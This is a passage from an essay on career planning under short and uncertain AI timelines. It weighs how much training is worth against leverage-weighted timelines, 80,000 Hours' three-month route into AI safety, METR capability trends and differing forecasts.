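Todd's figures look less decisive on this test. A tenfold gain over ten years is growth of about 26% a year. If everything else falls by 20% a year, acting after ten years has an expected impact only 7% higher than acting at the start. A hundredfold gain would make waiting worthwhile by a wide margin, but most people who spend ten years in government don't become that influential. The average result of such a career, including the people who got stuck or left, is a better estimate for a new graduate to use.

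Todd still thinks younger people should generally aim for the medium scenario, and that established people can concentrate on the short one because they have less left to gain from training. Two people with identical timelines can reasonably make opposite choices because they would improve at different rates. A 22-year-old might double their usefulness in two years, but few 45-year-olds do.

Short periods of training are easier to justify than long ones. On *The Cognitive Revolution*, Todd argued that someone who spends a year becoming 20% more productive will make up the lost year in four or five years, so the training is worth doing even with only five years left. The arithmetic is slightly off, because a year of training followed by four years at 1.2 times the original productivity produces 4.8 years' worth of work, compared with 5 without the training. To be worthwhile, the training has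 to raise productivity by more than 50% with three years left, 25% with five, and about 11% with ten. Any fall in leverage would raise all three figures. Todd added that many people can gain more than 20%, for instance by retraining in machine learning or moving into policy, and for them a year of training may well be worthwhile.

### Counting important decisions instead of years

Todd also said on the podcast that a timeline for career planning should cover the years when a person can have the most impact, which may include some after AGI. *Timelines to what?*, a post on the funder Coefficient Giving's Substack, quantifies a similar idea. The writer asks when people will make the most important decisions about AI, then gives more weight to periods when one person's work has more leverage.

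In this example, a student starts a two-year master's degree in public policy in January 2027. The degree makes them 40% more effective in each year after graduating, until the benefit runs out at the end of 2036. If they treat the end of 2033 as a deadline, the degree makes no difference to how much they get done by then, because five years of work at 1.4 times their usual effectiveness equal seven years of ordinary work.

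The writer then replaces the deadline with a rough estimate from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt of how the important decisions are spread over time, and multiplies each share by a guess at leverage:

| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

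Without the leverage weights, the degree is the better choice, because the student misses the 15 points before 2029 but gains 18 (40% of the next 45). With the weights, starting work immediately is better, because the student misses 44 points and gains only about 17. The degree would have to double the student's effectiveness to break even.

The writer borrows two reasons from Greenblatt for giving short timelines extra weight. The first is that AI will probably be more neglected if timelines are short, because world leaders and many others will have less time to notice it. The second is that people can target their work better if AGI is close, because they already know roughly which companies, methods and politicians will matter. Both reasons are plausible, but the multiplier of 3 is a guess. The writer adapted it from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and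 warns that it may be completely wrong. A much lower multiplier would be enough in this example, because the degree is the worse choice if work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in the following eight years.

Some researchers doubt that short timelines offer more leverage. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which Forethought describes as a rough research note, compares worlds in which companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Longer timelines give people more time to build up money, staff and understanding. Forethought also estimates that if humanity avoids an AI takeover, the future will be 30–50% more valuable in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because a slower transition makes it less likely that a few people will seize power. Preventing a takeover is therefore worth more in the 2035 case, so the 2027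 case offers someone more leverage only if they can reduce takeover risk by at least 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in it.

Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably meet that condition. It estimates that work on preventing a takeover has the most leverage if AGI is 2 to 10 years away, with leverage peaking toward the shorter end of that range for people doing the work and toward the longer end for people funding it. Other efforts to improve the future, such as preventing coups that rely on AI, probably have the most leverage if AGI is more than ten years away.

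This matters for the master's degree because the calculation assumes that new policy workers are as effective on their first day as they are later, which few people are. If the student would achieve only a third of the assumed amount in 2027 and 2028, missing those years loses about 15 points instead of 44, and the degree again comes out slightly ahead. Applicants could better estimate how much they would achieve early on by applying for policy jobs before accepting a place on the degree, and by asking people in those jobs what they did in their first two years.

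## Advice in 2026: steps of months and frequent review

Someone choosing between a job and more training can learn a lot by trying to get the job. 80,000 Hours now tells people who want to work in AI safety that they may be able to do so in about three months. In a May 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for the charity, Todd said that many people had made dramatic career changes within months. In the interview notes, Qureshi directs listeners to a new three-month guide by Matt Beard, a career advisor at the charity.

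### Getting into AI safety in three months

The route starts with a couple of dozen hours of reading and listening, or about seven weeks at half an hour a day. The goal is to be able to talk to someone in the field for 30 minutes and convince them that you understand the main problems and a few possible solutions. People also need their own tentative view of how fast AI will progress and which organisations have sensible plans. AI safety employers look for this even when hiring for non-research jobs, and they sometimes reject experienced professionals who can't show it.

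People then test what they are good at, as quickly as possible. They read job advertisements to see which skills employers want, and try out the work over a weekend or a few evenings so that they don't spend a year on something they find unbearably dull. They might write a blog post about a think tank's report, or build a data dashboard that someone could use.

They should start applying early, even if they doubt they are ready. The suggested split is about 25% of applications to dream jobs, 50% to the jobs they are mainly aiming for, and the rest to safer jobs outside AI safety where they could build skills for a year. This is a bit like pursuing every part of an A/B/Z plan at once.

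Meanwhile, they should talk to people who already do the work. A good question to ask them, from 80,000 Hours' interview with Todd, is what to do next to be in the best possible position to get this job in three months. People should also publish what they produce. Almost 40 AI safety organisations consistently recommended this in a survey by the charity, because employers may have only a few minutes for each application.

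Most of the evidence that this works comes from people who succeeded. Nearly everyone who found work in AI safety after talking to the advisor behind these steps had followed them, but we don't know how many people followed them and found nothing. Readers would want to know that before resigning from a job. *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy* is a first-person account by someone who expected to need several years to build skills and connections, but found a policy job three months after leaving software engineering in 2023. It includes a warning that the story may not apply to anyone else.

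The route is plausibly quicker in AI safety than in most fields. The field has grown by about 3,000% in eight years, or more than 50% a year. Organisations growing that fast have to hire people from elsewhere, and few applicants can have a long record in the field. If growth slows, or if applicants arrive faster than jobs, three months will be less realistic.

Todd says many of the jobs are very competitive. The advisors warn that rejections hurt, especially after someone has worked hard on a problem they care about. They also think half an hour a day for a few months gets people further than a couple of frenzied weekends followed by giving up.

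People who get no offers can instead spend one or two years learning a useful skill elsewhere. Todd suggests a start-up, government or work on a different problem. They can also help without changing jobs, by donating, correcting misconceptions about AI or building political support for a pause in its development.

But people who do get an offer typically stay in the job for a year or two before they reassess. Some fellowships last only three months, but others last one or two years. So for most people, the job lasts about as long as it did in the early advice. Finding the job and testing whether it is realistic are the steps that now take months.

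### Waiting for a window in policy

In the summer of 2026, someone who works on AI policy posted more radical advice on the Effective Altruism Forum. The writer thought AI would probably be able to fully automate AI research in about four years, with roughly a 10% chance of this within one year. It would be hard to plan a career for the period after that automation.

The writer describes an ordinary career as producing about 2 points of impact a year for more than 30 years. Spending the early years gaining credentials makes sense in such a career because there are decades left to use them. In AI policy, the writer expects most of a person's impact to come in a few short periods when governments suddenly want to act, and nobody can reliably predict when these will come.

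The writer's main comparison is with March 2020, when the world began to react to COVID. Some of the people who mattered most had spent years writing pandemic plans, while others had no special preparation but were in the right place and moved quickly. The writer therefore recommends doing useful policy work now while keeping the contacts and flexibility needed to switch when an opportunity arises.

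People should plan a few months at a time and run lots of small experiments. They should even retry things that failed recently, because a proposal that policymakers ignored in March might interest them in August. In this situation, spending six years on a PhD before doing anything useful seems insane to the writer.

Unpredictable windows of opportunity don't by themselves make long training a worse choice. If windows are equally likely to open in any month of the next four years, someone who takes a one-year course will miss a quarter of them on average. They would lose the same share of their impact if it were spread evenly over the four years. The case against the six-year PhD is that there may be less than six years left, and that case is equally strong with or without windows.

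The windows do make it more valuable to be able to move quickly. If a window stays open for two months, a person who can switch projects within a week will catch most of it, while a person who has to give three months' notice will miss it. This is a reason to have some savings, a flexible employer and friends in several organisations. People can have all of these while staying in one job for years.

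The COVID example also supports long preparation more than the rest of the advice does. The pandemic plans were useful in March 2020 because people had started writing them years earlier, without knowing when anyone would need them.

The writer has seen many people go from knowing very little to being a leading expert on a narrow policy question within 12 months, and suggests studying what they did week by week. This has the same weakness as Todd's advice to study people who advanced quickly, because people who tried the same things without success are harder to find. Still, such fast progress is plausible because some questions in AI policy are so new that nobody has more than a couple of years' head start, and a determined person can read almost everything about them in a few months.

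### Forecasts at the end of 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks progress using time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had horizons of about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. If the trend continued through a two-year master's degree, horizons would grow about a hundredfold, to more than a year of full-time work.

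That result applies to tasks whose answers can be checked. METR found that models were weaker at tasks that need judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Someone choosing what to learn has some reason to prefer work that depends on this kind of judgment, though nobody knows how long the gap will last.

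The speed of the trend seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current rate they grow by that much in just over four months. However, METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time too.

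Earlier in November, METR also estimated how much AI is speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson moved strongly towards shorter timelines as a result, but only moderately towards expecting progress to keep accelerating once AI had automated the research.

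Most forecasters have recently underestimated how fast AI would progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those in September 2026.

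Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that their predictions for the next six months were about right if given 6 to 18 months. Most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't have large effects on GDP or employment by now. A person can therefore be right about rapid progress in AI and still find that most employers want much the same things as last year.

Forecasters still disagree by about a decade:

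| Forecaster | What they are forecasting | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters Todd spoke to in February 2026 | Automated AI research | 10% by the end of 2026 |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | Automated AI research | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Ryan Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research | 25% by September 2028, 50% by March 2031 |
| Toby Ord, University of Oxford | Transformative AI | 50% by 2038 |

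The Greenblatt figures are a rough summary from *Timelines to what?*. The first two estimates come from Todd's interview in May, six months before METR's November reports, so those forecasters may have changed their minds since.

Some of the gap comes from the definitions. Ord told Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that AI would count as transformative only if it could take over the world and had doubled the pace of progress in science and technology. That could happen years after AI automates AI research. Ord also thinks a superintelligent AI might start out like a brilliant new graduate and need from six months to 20 years to learn a senior job. If so, experience would stay valuable for a while, even after AI became smarter than experienced workers.

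Ord can't rule out transformative AI within nine months, but objects to telling everyone to work only on projects that produce results within a year or two. Ord would prefer different people to specialise in different timelines. In reply to this kind of argument, a reader of *Broad timelines* said that work aimed at short timelines usually stays useful if AI takes longer, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI arrives sooner. This gives people who could do either a reason to lean towards short-term work, but it doesn't help a student who has nothing to offer yet.

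### When employers change what they reward

A career ladder can change well before AGI arrives. Academics have usually needed a long list of good papers to get a job. AI makes papers easier to produce, so a recent one is weaker evidence of what its author can do alone. Hiring committees could respond by counting only a few recent papers and testing how well candidates understand them.

If hiring rules changed, a student who had spent three years of a PhD publishing as much as possible would have little time to adjust before applying for jobs, while one who had concentrated on understanding one area deeply would hardly need to change anything. Both students planned several years ahead, but only the first plan would have failed, because it depended on a particular hiring rule.

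Todd makes a similar point about people who want to protect their income. He thinks a student who could become a consultant would usually be wrong to retrain as a plumber on the grounds that AI will take longer to automate physical work. Consultants earn much more than plumbers today, and it could be a long time before plumbers earn more. The student would probably do better in an office job that relies on social skills, management or messy problems, and could change jobs again later. Someone who was already torn between university and a trade has a stronger reason than before to choose the trade.

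### Uncertain timelines and short timelines

Short AI timelines and uncertain ones affect career plans differently, though people often cite them together as a single reason to focus on the next step. Someone who knew that AGI would arrive in exactly three years could sensibly write a detailed three-year plan. Someone who shares Ord's view that the timeline is very uncertain and probably not short has good reason to keep reviewing their plans, but could still decide to do a PhD.

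Uncertainty makes learning and the ability to change course more valuable. A short timeline makes long plans less valuable, but it also leaves less time to use what a person learns. Someone who takes two-year steps gets 15 choices in a thirty-year career. With three years left, they get one or two, so there is very little point in taking a job to keep later options open.

The example of the graduate choosing between two fields shows how much this matters. Committing immediately was worth 6 on average, and finding out first which field suited them was worth 8. Suppose these are values per year, and the graduate produces nothing while finding out:

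| Years left | Commit now | Explore for a year first | Explore for three months first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 16 | 22 |
| 10 | 60 | 72 | 78 |
| 30 | 180 | 232 | 238 |

In this example, exploring fields is better than picking one at random only if it takes less than a quarter of the remaining time. Someone with thirty years left clearly benefits from exploring, and it hardly matters whether they spend a year or three months on it. For someone with three years left, a year of exploring is worse than picking at random, but three months is still better.

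Short tests are less reliable. If three months of exploring gave the right answer about each field only 75% of the time, the graduate could expect 7 a year afterwards, or about 19 over three years, still slightly better than 18. The table also assumes that people who commit can't switch later. Some would realize they had chosen badly and leave, so the true advantage of exploring first is smaller.

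This is the best argument for the three-month route, but it supports quick tests much more than quick job changes. If it takes two months to become useful in a new job, someone who moves every three months spends two-thirds of their time getting started, compared with a twelfth for someone who moves every two years. So it is reasonable to review a plan every few months and usually decide to stay.

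Frequent reviews are useful only if something could change the decision. Davidson's view of timelines shifted a lot after one report, and news like that might lead someone about to start a long degree to reconsider. But someone who has just started a good job in AI policy would probably carry on whether AGI was three years away or ten.

Uncertainty matters most to students and new graduates, who know least about what suits them and can learn a lot from a few small tests. They also lose the most if timelines are short, since they may run out of time before they can use what they learn. Experienced lawyers or managers usually know what they are good at, so they need to explore less. For them, a short timeline is mainly a reason to find out soon whether an AI organisation would hire them as they are.

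For people partway through a long training program, only the remaining time matters. A doctoral student with one year left of a six-year PhD is deciding only whether to spend one more year. Given the same AI forecast, an applicant could reasonably decide not to start a PhD and this student could reasonably decide to finish.
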